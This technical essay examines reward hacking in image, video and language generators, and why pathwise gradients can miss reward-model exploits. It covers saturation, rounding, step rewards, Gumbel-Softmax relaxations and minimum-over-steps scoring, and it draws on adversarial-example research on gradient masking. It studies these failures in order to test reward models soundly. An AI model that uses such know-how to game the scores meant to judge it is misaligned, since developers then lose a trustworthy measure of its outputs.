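# Gradient masking and the testing of reward models against exploitation

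## Reward models, training through their gradients, and gradient masking

A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs, such as paragraphs, images, video clips or the movements of a simulated robot. Developers use the score as the target when they train another model or select among its outputs. They use reward models because the quality they care about, usually whether people would judge an output good, is slow and expensive to measure directly. A neural network that approximates human judgements can score millions of outputs cheaply.

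The training data usually consist of comparisons. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt $c$ and prefers one, $x^+$, to the other, $x^-$. The developer then fits the reward model $R$ by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(c,x^+) - R(c,x^-)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of how developers adapt video generators after their initial training, give this as the typical objective. The loss shrinks as the preferred output pulls ahead of the other. It constrains the scores only on the kinds of output that people compared, and leaves them to the network's extrapolation everywhere else.

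*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageReward, a common reward model for images, was built with 137,000 of those comparisons, and another, HPSv2, with 798,090. Reward models still make many mistakes. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained image reward models at five sizes. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, agreed with the recorded preference on 78% of held-out pairs from its own data and 81% of pairs from public datasets. Some of the remaining mismatches probably reflect disagreement among people, and the rest are the model's errors.

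An error rate like that does little harm when outputs are chosen at random. It matters once something optimizes against the score, because optimization favors the highest-scoring outputs, which score high partly because they are good and partly because the reward model overrates them. An exploit is an output that the reward model scores high but that is bad by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. Training that drifts into exploits is usually called reward hacking.

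The results are easy to see in image generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes scores that keep rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours oversaturate. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), generators trained on a model of human preference collapsed to a few recurring styles and templates. Generators trained on automatic checks did worse, and their backgrounds thinned out or vanished. Li and colleagues list exaggerated motion and over-smoothed dynamics for video.

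If a developer trains a generator against a reward model and sees no exploitation, the reward model may have no exploits that the generator could reach, or it may have exploits that the training had no way to find. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about how training uses a reward model.

### Two ways of following a score

The generator, which is the model under training, has parameters $\theta$ and produces the output $x$ with probability $p_\theta(x)$. To raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x)]$, training estimates the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ and takes small steps along it. Estimating this gradient is difficult because $x$ is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on $\theta$, so the derivative has to pass through the random draw. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys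 the general problem, and two of the solutions it covers are relevant here.

The pathwise gradient starts by writing the output as an ordinary function of the parameters and some noise, $x = g(\theta, \varepsilon)$. In a diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, $g$ is the entire denoising run. Since the distribution of $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $\theta$, the derivative can move inside the expectation, and the chain rule gives

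$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x R(x)\right], \qquad x = g(\theta,\varepsilon).$$

The factor $\nabla_x R(x)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. The factor $\partial g/\partial\theta$ converts those rates into changes to the generator's parameters. To compute the full gradient, a developer draws noise, runs the generator, scores the result, and backpropagates from the score through the reward model and then through the generator. This gradient is also called the first-order gradient or the reparameterization gradient.

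The score-function gradient never differentiates the reward model. It rests on the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, which turns the derivative of the expectation back into an expectation that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int R(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here the developer draws a batch of outputs, scores them, and adjusts the generator to make high scorers more likely. Subtracting a baseline from $R(x)$, such as the average score of other outputs for the same prompt, reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The update then raises the probability of outputs that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it. This estimator is also called REINFORCE, the likelihood-ratio gradient or the zeroth-order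 gradient. Most reinforcement learning on reward models uses a refinement of it, either PPO, which limits how far one update can move the generator, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt.

Each estimator has drawbacks. Pathwise training needs a differentiable reward, and it must store or recompute every generation step that it differentiates through. To reduce this burden, some of the methods that Lamba and colleagues review take shortcuts. DRaFT can stop the backward pass after the last few denoising steps, and AlignProp trains only small adapter modules. Score-function training has noisy gradient estimates instead. As Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) point out in *ReDiF*, a single score multiplies a sum of terms, one for each generation step, so the variance grows with the number of steps.

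The information that each estimator takes from the reward model matters most for exploitation. Pathwise training uses the reward model's slope at the generator's current outputs, while score-function training uses only the reward model's values. For a smooth reward and the same random generator, the two estimators agree in expectation, but they can differ greatly when the reward is not smooth.

### Where developers use each one

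Pathwise training is common for image and video generators, whose outputs are continuous. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a large commercial video generator trained by directly maximizing the combined score of several reward models, and reports that this was more effective than PPO, GRPO and a method that learns directly from preference pairs. Score-function methods are also common for these generators, and some groups use both. In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026), Weng, Liang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter video model with VADER, a pathwise method, and a 1.3-billion-parameter one with a form of GRPO.

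Continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot, is a less direct case. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes experiments that train a simulated runner on learned reward models with the soft actor-critic algorithm. This algorithm uses a pathwise gradient, but the gradient passes through a value network, which estimates future reward. The reward model affects the gradient only through the scores used to train the value network. Either network could therefore have an uninformative slope.

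Language-model training mostly uses the score-function gradient. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot pass from the score back to the parameters through the step where the model picks a token. A score-function update needs only the gradient of the log-probability, which is why, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods work for language-model rewards when the reward process is not differentiable. *RRPO* (2025) describes an exception, a speech model that generates tokens but still trains pathwise using the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice of a token with a smooth approximation.

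People who work with both estimators tend to consider the pathwise one more dangerous. *RRPO* warns that the analytical gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model and can quickly push the generator into a degenerate solution. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) says first-order optimization carries a higher risk of reward hacking, and *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes repetitive structures and lost diversity to indiscriminate backpropagation of the reward.

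The experiment by Tighkhorshid and colleagues is consistent with that view but does not settle it. They trained a fast image generator to match a slow one, using either score-function or pathwise gradient estimates, with the same reward, starting point and budget for both. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, score-function training reached 18.84 and pathwise training 21.72 with a reward built from one image encoder. With four encoders, the figures were 18.60 and 19.76. But the pathwise runs also used a generator without randomness and a shortened backward pass, so the gap may not come from the estimator alone. Score-function training was not safe either, because its reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving.

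Pathwise training has a reputation for exploiting reward models more aggressively. A reward model that isn't exploited under it should therefore be a good one, but only if the gradient leads toward the model's errors.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem about a decade ago. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that the classifier labels wrongly even though it differs imperceptibly from some ordinary image $x$. The standard way to make one is to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, move the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat, while keeping $x'$ within a fixed distance of $x$. Pathwise training does the same with $\nabla_x R(x)$, but without the distance limit. Many researchers proposed defences and commonly supported them by showing that gradient attacks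 failed.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) named the flaw in many of these defences "gradient masking". A model masks its gradient when the gradient is not useful for finding inputs on which the model errs, although such inputs exist. The paper's simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image the label of the most similar training image and so has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but still makes mistakes. Papernot and colleagues searched for such mistakes by querying the defended model for labels and training an ordinary network of their own on the answers. They then used this substitute's gradient to create images that might fool it, and tried those images on the original model.

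They tested the idea on defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a classifier's response around its training images. A one-step gradient attack on the distilled model failed when it used that model's own gradients, but succeeded at every setting they tried when it used the substitute's gradients.

Papernot and colleagues' results on adversarial training (training a classifier on adversarial examples with the correct labels) are more instructive because they include one case that seems to be gradient masking and one that seems to be real protection. When the training examples involved only small changes to the image (0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), a direct attack of size 0.3 fooled the classifier 10% of the time, and images from the substitute fooled it 39% of the time. The attack with less access to the model succeeded almost four times as often, which makes sense only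 if the model's own gradient was misleading. When the training examples involved changes of 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. Papernot and colleagues took this as real protection against larger changes. That may be right, but both attacks took a single step, and a stronger attack might have fooled the classifier more often.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how widespread the problem had become in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from how a defence is built, and they distinguish three kinds.

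- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. A defence may contain an operation with no derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable. A fully differentiable defence can have the same problem if following its gradient does not lead to a higher loss overall.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness when the classifier runs, for instance a random resizing of each image. A gradient from a single draw is then a poor estimate of the gradient that matters, which is the average over draws.
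- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations. If a defence feeds an image through a network many times over, the derivative is a product of many factors and can shrink to almost nothing or grow beyond use.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence was claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly by repairing or replacing the faulty gradients, in each case under the conditions that the defence's designers had set. Without any adversarial training that their designers had added, the six were between 0% and 9% accurate on attacked images. The seventh was 55% accurate.

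The two defences that did not mask their gradients, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. So an informative gradient allows a gradient attack to measure a model's robustness fairly, but it does not show that the model is robust.

Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces a form of it to label smoothing, a routine training technique that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Masking also remains a problem even though researchers know about it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a recent defence, finds a loss surface full of spikes that trap gradient descent, and ranks masking among the most common reasons that a defence looks effective and then fails.

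### From classifiers to reward models

"Pathwise training did not exploit this reward model" has the same form as "gradient attacks did not fool this classifier". In both cases, someone followed the input gradient of a learned function and did not reach an input where the function errs. There may be no such inputs nearby, or the gradient may not lead to them.

Wu and colleagues write that their large reward models keep a high variance of scores during training, "proving their resistance to hacking". They trained the image generators with ReFL, a pathwise method that backpropagates the score of a predicted final image. They argue that a generator that has found an exploit keeps producing the same kind of high-scoring image, so the variance of its scores collapses. The variance did collapse under their small reward models, but it stayed high under the 26-billion-parameter one.

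One would also expect a wide spread if the large model's gradient was less informative for training. The gradient must have been of some use, since human ratings of how well the images matched their prompts rose from 74.1 to 84.8 for one of the generators. But a gradient can improve images without leading training to the ones that the reward model overrates. The higher ratings are evidence only about the images that training reached, so they can't rule out that masking kept it from reaching others.

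Attacks on classifiers are an imperfect analogy for exploits of reward models, mainly because an attack on a classifier stays close to a given image. A typical limit in the 2018 tests was 8 brightness levels out of 256. Such a limit keeps the search small and means the correct label is known, because an image that looks just like a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. A generator has no such starting point and may produce anything, and flaws like a missing background or an oversaturated sky are far outside any such limit. This leaves much more room for exploits, and a high score on a strange new output isn't enough to tell whether the output is an exploit or an improvement.

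Training also differs from an attack in what it optimizes. An attacker optimizes each image separately and can change any pixel. Training adjusts one set of parameters across thousands of prompts, so an exploit will show up only if the generator can learn to produce it fairly reliably. In that respect a training run is a weaker search than an attack, and its failure to find exploits is weaker evidence that none exist.

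### What a claim of resistance has to specify

Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nobody can run every attack, but Athalye and colleagues could still reach firm verdicts because each defence came with stated limits on the attacker. A claim about a reward model needs limits too, and becomes testable once it specifies the optimizer, the feasible set, the search budget and what counts as an exploit.

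"Optimizer" here means the gradient estimator, the algorithm around it, and anything the developer does to the score before optimizing it. For example, Weng and colleagues replace the raw score $R$ with $-\eta\,\mathrm{softplus}\big((T-R)/\eta\big)$, where softplus is a smooth version of "zero or the number, whichever is larger", $T$ is a target level taken from real examples, and $\eta$ sets how gradual the transition is. The slope of this function is close to one when $R$ is well below $T$, one half at $T$, and close to zero far above it, so training barely pushes the generator toward very high scores. This is a sensible way to protect a generator, but it does not change the reward model, so if no exploits appear, the transformation may be the reason.

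The feasible set is the set of outputs that the optimizer is allowed to produce. It depends on the prompts, the generator, and any restraint that keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which lowers the generator's reward as its output distribution moves away from the original one. Training only a small adapter has a similar effect. If a reward model resists exploitation under a strong penalty, it has been tested on familiar outputs, and the result does not show that it would resist exploitation with the penalty removed.

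The search budget is the number of reward-model evaluations or optimization steps. Tighkhorshid and colleagues stopped after 400 updates and 3,200 generated samples because artifacts from reward hacking appeared in longer runs. Finding no exploitation within 400 updates would therefore not have shown that the reward could withstand longer optimization.

A definition of an exploit has to specify what score counts as high and who or what decides that an output is bad. The judge cannot be the reward model under test. Score variance is a weak criterion because it detects only exploits that make the outputs alike. A generator could produce a wide variety of images, all with some defect that the reward model fails to penalize, and the variance would stay high.

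Wu and colleagues' finding is narrower than their wording. ReFL training that started from one image generator and one video generator did not collapse the spread of scores under the largest reward model within the length of their training curves, and people rated the resulting images and videos as better matches to their prompts. They also tried a gradient-free search, in which a lighter variant of the reward model discarded weak candidates partway through generation, and the human rating of the images again rose, from 74.1 to 80.5. This is some evidence from outside the pathwise route, though the search was meant to improve images, not to find failures. It remains open whether PPO, GRPO or a very large number of samples from the same generators would turn up images or videos that the 26-billion-parameter model overrates.

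## How a reward model can hide an exploit from its own gradient

Pathwise training can miss an exploit for several reasons, and the reason determines whether sampling would find it. Sometimes only the gradient is uninformative, and the scores still indicate where the exploit is. When the scores are flat too, PPO, GRPO and best-of-N (drawing N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one) do no better than backpropagation.

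The mechanisms are easiest to compare when the output is a single number $x$, which the generator draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training can change only $\theta$. One pathwise sample is $R'(x)$, the slope of the reward at the drawn output. One score-function sample is $R(x)(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, the reward multiplied by a measure of how far the output fell from the mean. The average of many samples of either kind estimates $dJ/d\theta$, the rate at which the expected reward rises with $\theta$. A rough standard is that an estimate is usable when it is twice its standard error. If single samples have mean $g$ and variance $V$, meeting this standard takes about $4V/g^2$ samples.

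### Steps and thresholds

Some rewards jump. A developer may add a bonus when a detector finds the requested object in an image, or use a judge that gives whole-number grades. The simplest case is a reward of 1 if $x \geq 1$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, so that the threshold lies two standard deviations above the mean and the generator reaches it 2.3% of the time. Raising $\theta$ would make success more frequent, at a rate of

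$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\varphi(2)}{0.5} = 0.108,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. But the reward is flat on both sides of the threshold, so every pathwise sample is exactly 0. Taking more samples doesn't help, and since the samples never vary, the wrong answer also looks perfectly precise.

A score-function sample is 0 when the output fails and at least 4 when it succeeds. These samples average 0.108, the correct value, with a variance of 0.51. A usable estimate needs about 175 samples, of which only about four will be successes.

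In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use a step like this as their basic counterexample to pathwise training. They study simulated physics, where collisions cause the jumps, but the argument applies to any reward. They prove that the score-function estimate is right on average even when the reward jumps, as long as the added noise is Gaussian, the policy is smooth, and the costs and dynamics grow no faster than a polynomial. Their proof for the pathwise estimate also requires the cost to be continuously differentiable and the dynamics to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that their steepness is bounded near each point.

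In their experiments, the two estimators led to different solutions. One task was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. Pathwise training stalled where the objective was flat, while score-function training found the best throw. In another task, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible, but aiming for slightly too much made the ball miss the bar. Pathwise training passed that point and could not recover, whereas score-function training stopped safely short of it. A pathwise gradient can therefore miss a sudden penalty, just as it can miss a sudden bonus.

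A reward that mixes smooth and stepped terms is probably the most common case in practice, and it's easy to overlook because the gradient isn't zero. *VisFly-Lab* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone racing through four gates. Its reward falls smoothly with distance from the next gate and includes a constant bonus for passing through. Backpropagation gets a gradient from the distance term but none from the bonus, although only the bonus discourages the drone from hovering near a gate without entering it. The same would happen to an image generator trained on a smooth aesthetic score plus a bonus from a text detector. Pathwise training would improve the aesthetics but get no gradient from the bonus, so a detector that accepts gibberish would go unexploited until someone switched to GRPO.

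Sampling also fails if the generator rarely reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, five standard deviations from the mean, the generator reaches it about once in 3.5 million draws, and a usable score-function estimate takes about 14 million samples. With an ordinary number of samples, every score is 0, so the score-function estimate of the gradient is 0 too.

### Steep but continuous rewards

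Most neural networks have no true jumps, so in theory their pathwise gradients are correct on average. But estimating that average accurately can take many samples.

If we replace the jump at 1 with a straight ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of only 0.001, the slope on the ramp is 1,000. A draw lands there with probability 0.000108, so the pathwise samples average 0.108, which is the correct gradient. But in a batch of 100 draws, there is a 98.9% chance that none lands on the ramp, and training then receives a gradient of 0 with no visible variance. In the other 1.1% of batches, it receives a gradient of about 10, some 90 times too large. A usable pathwise estimate takes about 37,000 samples, while the score-function estimate still takes about 175 because it depends on the height of the ramp and hardly at all on its steepness.

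Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". A random quantity $z$ has $(\beta, \Delta, S)$-empirical bias if there is an event, with probability at least $1-\beta$, in which $z$ stays within $S$ of its conditional mean and that conditional mean is at least $\Delta$ from the true mean. Here the event is that a sample misses the ramp, with $\beta = 0.000108$, $\Delta = 0.108$ and $S = 0$. The definition covers estimates that nearly always agree with one another on a wrong value. Narrowing the ramp makes this worse, because the true variance grows in inverse proportion to the width while a typical batch shows no variance.

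Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the effect. With a very steep sigmoid, the variance within a small batch was far below the actual error. To test how much this matters in standard robot-control tasks, they tried to provoke the problem by making ground contacts 10 times stiffer for a simulated four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a hopping one. A method designed to detect empirical bias still did no better than weighting the two estimators by their measured variances. That weighting should have failed badly if the measured variances had been misleading, so ordinary noise seems to have been the bigger obstacle.

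Both papers are about physics, where contact stiffness is a known setting. Nobody sets the steepness of a learned reward model, and it is an open question how often such a model contains ramps narrow enough to matter. Still, their result suggests that empirical bias may not explain every failed pathwise run.

### Saturation

Many reward models end in a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns an unbounded number $z$, the logit, into a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is 0.25 at $z=0$ but 0.000045, about 5,500 times smaller, at $z=10$ and $z=-10$.

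Saturation has different effects at the two ends. At $z=-10$ the generator's outputs score almost 0, and the gradient toward an exploit at $z=10$ is tiny even though the exploit would score almost 1. At $z=10$ the outputs already score 0.99995, so there is almost nothing to gain, and the reward provides little incentive to move toward or avoid outputs with even larger logits, which may well be exploits.

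Score-function gradients shrink by about the same factor, because the sigmoid's small slope also shrinks the differences between scores. Best-of-N is unaffected because the sigmoid preserves order, so the output with the largest logit still has the highest score.

In practice, optimizers undo part of the shrinkage. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When the gradient $g$ is steady, the step is proportional to

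$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon},$$

so a constant factor in $g$ cancels, unless $g$ is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives the usual value of this stabilizing constant as about $10^{-8}$. Suppose that a parameter's gradient would be 0.001 if the sigmoid had a slope of 1. At a logit of 10 the gradient is $4.5\times10^{-8}$, and Adam still takes 82% of a full step. At a logit of 15 it takes 3%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same problem in a different kind of training, where averaging over large batches made gradients very small, and solved it by lowering $\epsilon$ to $6.25\times10^{-10}$. In the example, that would raise the step at a logit of 15 to 33%. Whether a saturated reward model appears to resist pathwise training can thus depend on a setting that few people would think to report.

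However, Adam can only rescale the whole update. If a batch contains one output at a logit of 0 and many at a logit of 10, the output at 0 still counts as much as 5,500 of the others after rescaling. A KL penalty causes a similar problem because it isn't saturated and can outweigh what remains of the reward gradient.

For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The results, called advantages, set how strongly GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each image. Four images with logits of 9, 10, 11 and 12 have scores that differ by at most 0.00012, but their advantages are $-1.64$, $0.05$, $0.68$ and $0.91$. These are as large as they would be if the scores had ranged from 0 to 1. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which matters here because the standard deviation is only 0.000046. A constant of 0.000001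 leaves 98% of each advantage, and a constant of 0.0001 leaves 31%.

This makes score-function training better at finding exploits on saturated prompts, but also easier to mislead. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and attributes reward hacking in image generators to this. Common reward models score similar images almost identically, and GRPO turns the tiny differences into strong preferences. In the paper's experiments, one reward model pushed the generator toward oversaturated colours, and another pushed it toward unnaturally dark images.

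The division gives prompts with near-ties as much weight as prompts with clear differences. It cannot create a bias toward dark images, because it doesn't change the ranking of images within a group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows the problem with this weighting by splitting each score into true quality and noise. When the noise is large compared with the spread in quality, the division mostly magnifies noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that the normalized advantage is a biased estimate of the true one, and recommends discarding prompts whose outputs all score about the same. Discarding them will probably produce a better generator, but it makes training a worse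 test for exploits, because those prompts include the saturated ones, where the pathwise gradient is least informative.

### Rounding

Saturation only compresses the differences between scores, but rounding can erase them. Developers often run reward models in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. The most common format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent just below 1 are 1/256 apart. Any score above 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, and a sigmoid passes 0.998 at a logit of 6.2. The other 16-bit format, FP16, keeps eleven digits, so scores round to 1 above a logit of 8.3. In 32-bit arithmetic, they round to 1 above about 17.3.

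Once the scores are exactly 1, no method can tell the responses apart. Best-of-N has to break the tie arbitrarily. In GRPO, the group's scores have no spread, so all the advantages are 0. Backpropagation computes the sigmoid's slope from the rounded score, as $1\times(1-1)=0$, so Adam has no nonzero gradient to rescale. The low end is safer because floating-point numbers are packed much more densely near 0, so a score of 0.000045 isn't rounded to 0.

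A reward model that returns its raw logit is a partial exception. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart, so raw scores of 10.01 and 10.03 both round to 10 and sampling cannot distinguish them. The pathwise gradient survives because backpropagation ignores the rounding, so this is a rare case in which the gradient carries more information than the scores.

The ties can be common enough to matter. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studied rerankers, which score how relevant a document is to a query and so work much like reward models. With one reranker in bfloat16, a standard measure of ranking quality could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 depending only on the order of tied documents. Computing just the final scoring step in 32-bit arithmetic reduced this to 1.1 points, so most of the information had evidently survived the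 earlier layers and was lost in that step.

Higher precision doesn't fully solve the problem if the network is confident enough. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to classify ballot bubbles as marked or blank. For one image, the last layer gave 49.2 for "marked" and $-48.6$ for "blank". Even in 32-bit arithmetic, the resulting probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to these outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it was exactly zero.

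One of these networks kept 64% accuracy under a strong gradient attack using the standard loss, even when the attack could change every pixel by any amount. That can't be real robustness, since an attacker with that freedom could replace a filled bubble with an empty one. When Mahmood and colleagues based the loss on the difference between the two raw outputs, accuracy fell to 0% with changes of only 4 brightness levels out of 255. None of the networks had any defence. Their gradients were masked because they had become very confident on an easy task, and the same could happen to a reward model that learns an easy distinction.

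### Taking the minimum over steps

Process reward models score each step of a written solution, and some use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Suppose a solution has three steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The solution's score is 0.4, and its derivative is 1 with respect to the second step's score and 0 with respect to the other two. Changing the first or third step's score has no effect on the solution's score unless the changed score falls below 0.4.

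That alone is a mild limitation. If training raises the second step's score above 0.8, the third step has the lowest score and receives the gradient instead. The same is true of an ensemble of reward models when the developer keeps only the lowest score. The gradient passes through only one model at a time, but it is correct.

The more serious gap is that the generator can also delete the second step. The score would then jump from 0.4 to 0.8, even if the solution no longer made sense. A derivative describes only small changes to existing steps, so an attack that adjusts a solution with a fixed number of steps can't find this exploit, no matter how good its gradient is.

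Sampling can reveal the exploit as long as the generator sometimes omits the step. If it does so 5% of the time, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the log-odds of omission is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times (0.8-0.4) = 0.019$. This is small but positive, and it grows as omission becomes more common, up to a rate of 50%.

Changes of this kind do occur in reinforcement learning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that some language models learned to write their whole answer as one extremely long step, and others ended up with no steps at all. It attributes the single-step answers to the baseline used in training, which penalized answers with more steps, so the scoring rule was not the only cause. Still, reinforcement learning could clearly change the number of steps, and a gradient with respect to the text of existing steps would have given no warning of this.

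### Tokens and their continuous stand-ins

Generating text involves a step function at every token. One can write the choice of a token as a function of the model's parameters and some noise, which is the form that pathwise training needs. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes the standard way to do this, the Gumbel-Max trick, which draws a noise value from a Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the largest sum. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. But a small change in the logits almost never changes which sum is largest, so the derivative is 0, as it was for the threshold at 1.

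The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces the pick of a single option with a weighted blend of the options. *LEPO* (2026) uses it to let a language model reason in blends of tokens. It adds noise $-\log(-\log u)$ to each logit, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, then divides the noisy logits by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax to get the weights. For two tokens whose noisy logits differ by 2, $\tau$ affects the weights as follows:

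| Temperature | Weight of the losing token | Slope of the weights with respect to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.059 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the blend is almost a real token and the gradient is almost 0. On the rare draws where two tokens nearly tie, the slope can reach 2.5, which is another case of empirical bias. At a temperature of 4, the gradient is large enough to be useful, but the reward model scores a mixture of 62% of one word and 38% of another, which doesn't correspond to any text.

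A common compromise, the straight-through estimator, feeds the reward model the real token and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. The score is then the reward model's actual score for that token, but the gradient is an estimate based on a different function. Roughly the same applies to *RRPO*'s speech model, which trains through Gumbel-Softmax.

Finding a workable temperature can be difficult. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) used a relaxation of this kind to train a chess model's internal reasoning, dividing the logits by the temperature before adding noise. At a temperature of 1, the highest-scoring token was chosen almost every time, leaving almost no variation to learn from. At 8, the output was incoherent because noise across a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens outweighed the differences between the logits. A temperature of 4 worked, with all but the top 20 tokens excluded.

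A search that follows a relaxed gradient can therefore fail in two ways. It may climb toward blends of tokens that the reward model overrates but that turn into unremarkable text once each blend becomes a single token. It may also miss a string of tokens that the reward model overrates, because none of the blends around that string score well.

The score-function gradient has neither problem, since it uses only the scores of real text. If a model picks a token with probability 0.1, and that token leads to a score of 0.9 while the alternative leads to 0.2, the gradient with respect to the token's logit is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.063$. But an exploit that requires five specific tokens in a row, each with probability 1%, appears on average once in ten billion samples. Sampling from the model won't find it unless part of the string already earns a higher score.

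### Randomness inside the reward model

A reward model may score a random crop of an image or random frames from a video, or it may keep using dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network. As with randomized classifiers, the gradient from a single draw can then point the wrong way. Suppose the slope with respect to some feature of the output is 1.2 on half of the draws and $-1.0$ on the other half. The average slope is 0.1, but a single draw has the wrong sign half the time, and a usable estimate takes about 480 draws.

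Randomness of this kind can defeat a 20-step attack on a single image, but it's usually a minor problem for training. A run with thousands of updates uses fresh draws each time, and the errors average out as long as the reward is continuous for every fixed draw. So this randomness is a weak explanation for why a long pathwise run found no exploits, but a good one for a short run.

The exception is randomness that depends on the output. A language model judge might answer "good" with probability $p(x)$ and "bad" otherwise, and the developer might score the sampled answer as 1 or 0. The expected score is $p(x)$, which usually has an informative slope. But the sampled answer is another discrete choice, so backpropagating through it gives a gradient of 0, no matter how many draws are averaged. Using $p(x)$ itself as the score avoids the problem.

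Sampling methods stay correct on average in both cases, but the randomness increases their variance. Best-of-N also favors outputs whose scores are high by chance. If 100 outputs are equally good and the random part of each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score will be about 0.25 too high. That output would look like an exploit at first, but its advantage would disappear when it was scored again.

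### Long generation chains

The pathwise gradient is a product of two factors, and so far the problem has been in the reward model's factor, $\nabla_x R(x)$. The other factor, $\partial g/\partial\theta$, passes through every step of the generator. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, write out what this means for flow-matching image generators, close relatives of diffusion models. Each step of generation multiplies the backward signal by

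$$I - h_i J_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $h_i$ is the amount by which the noise level falls at step $i$, and the matrix $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's predicted direction of change with respect to the unfinished image. If each of 50 steps shrinks the signal by 20%, what reaches the first step is 0.000014 of the original. If each step enlarges it by 20%, the signal arrives 9,100 times too strong.

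Developers usually respond by cutting the chain. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that DRaFT-K, the truncated form of DRaFT, gives no guidance from the reward to any step before the last $K$. ReFL keeps only one late step. Early steps mostly settle an image's layout and late ones its detail, so optimizing through a cut chain should find exploits of texture and colour more easily than exploits of composition. The separation is only partial, because the same network runs at every step and an update meant for the late steps also changes the early ones.

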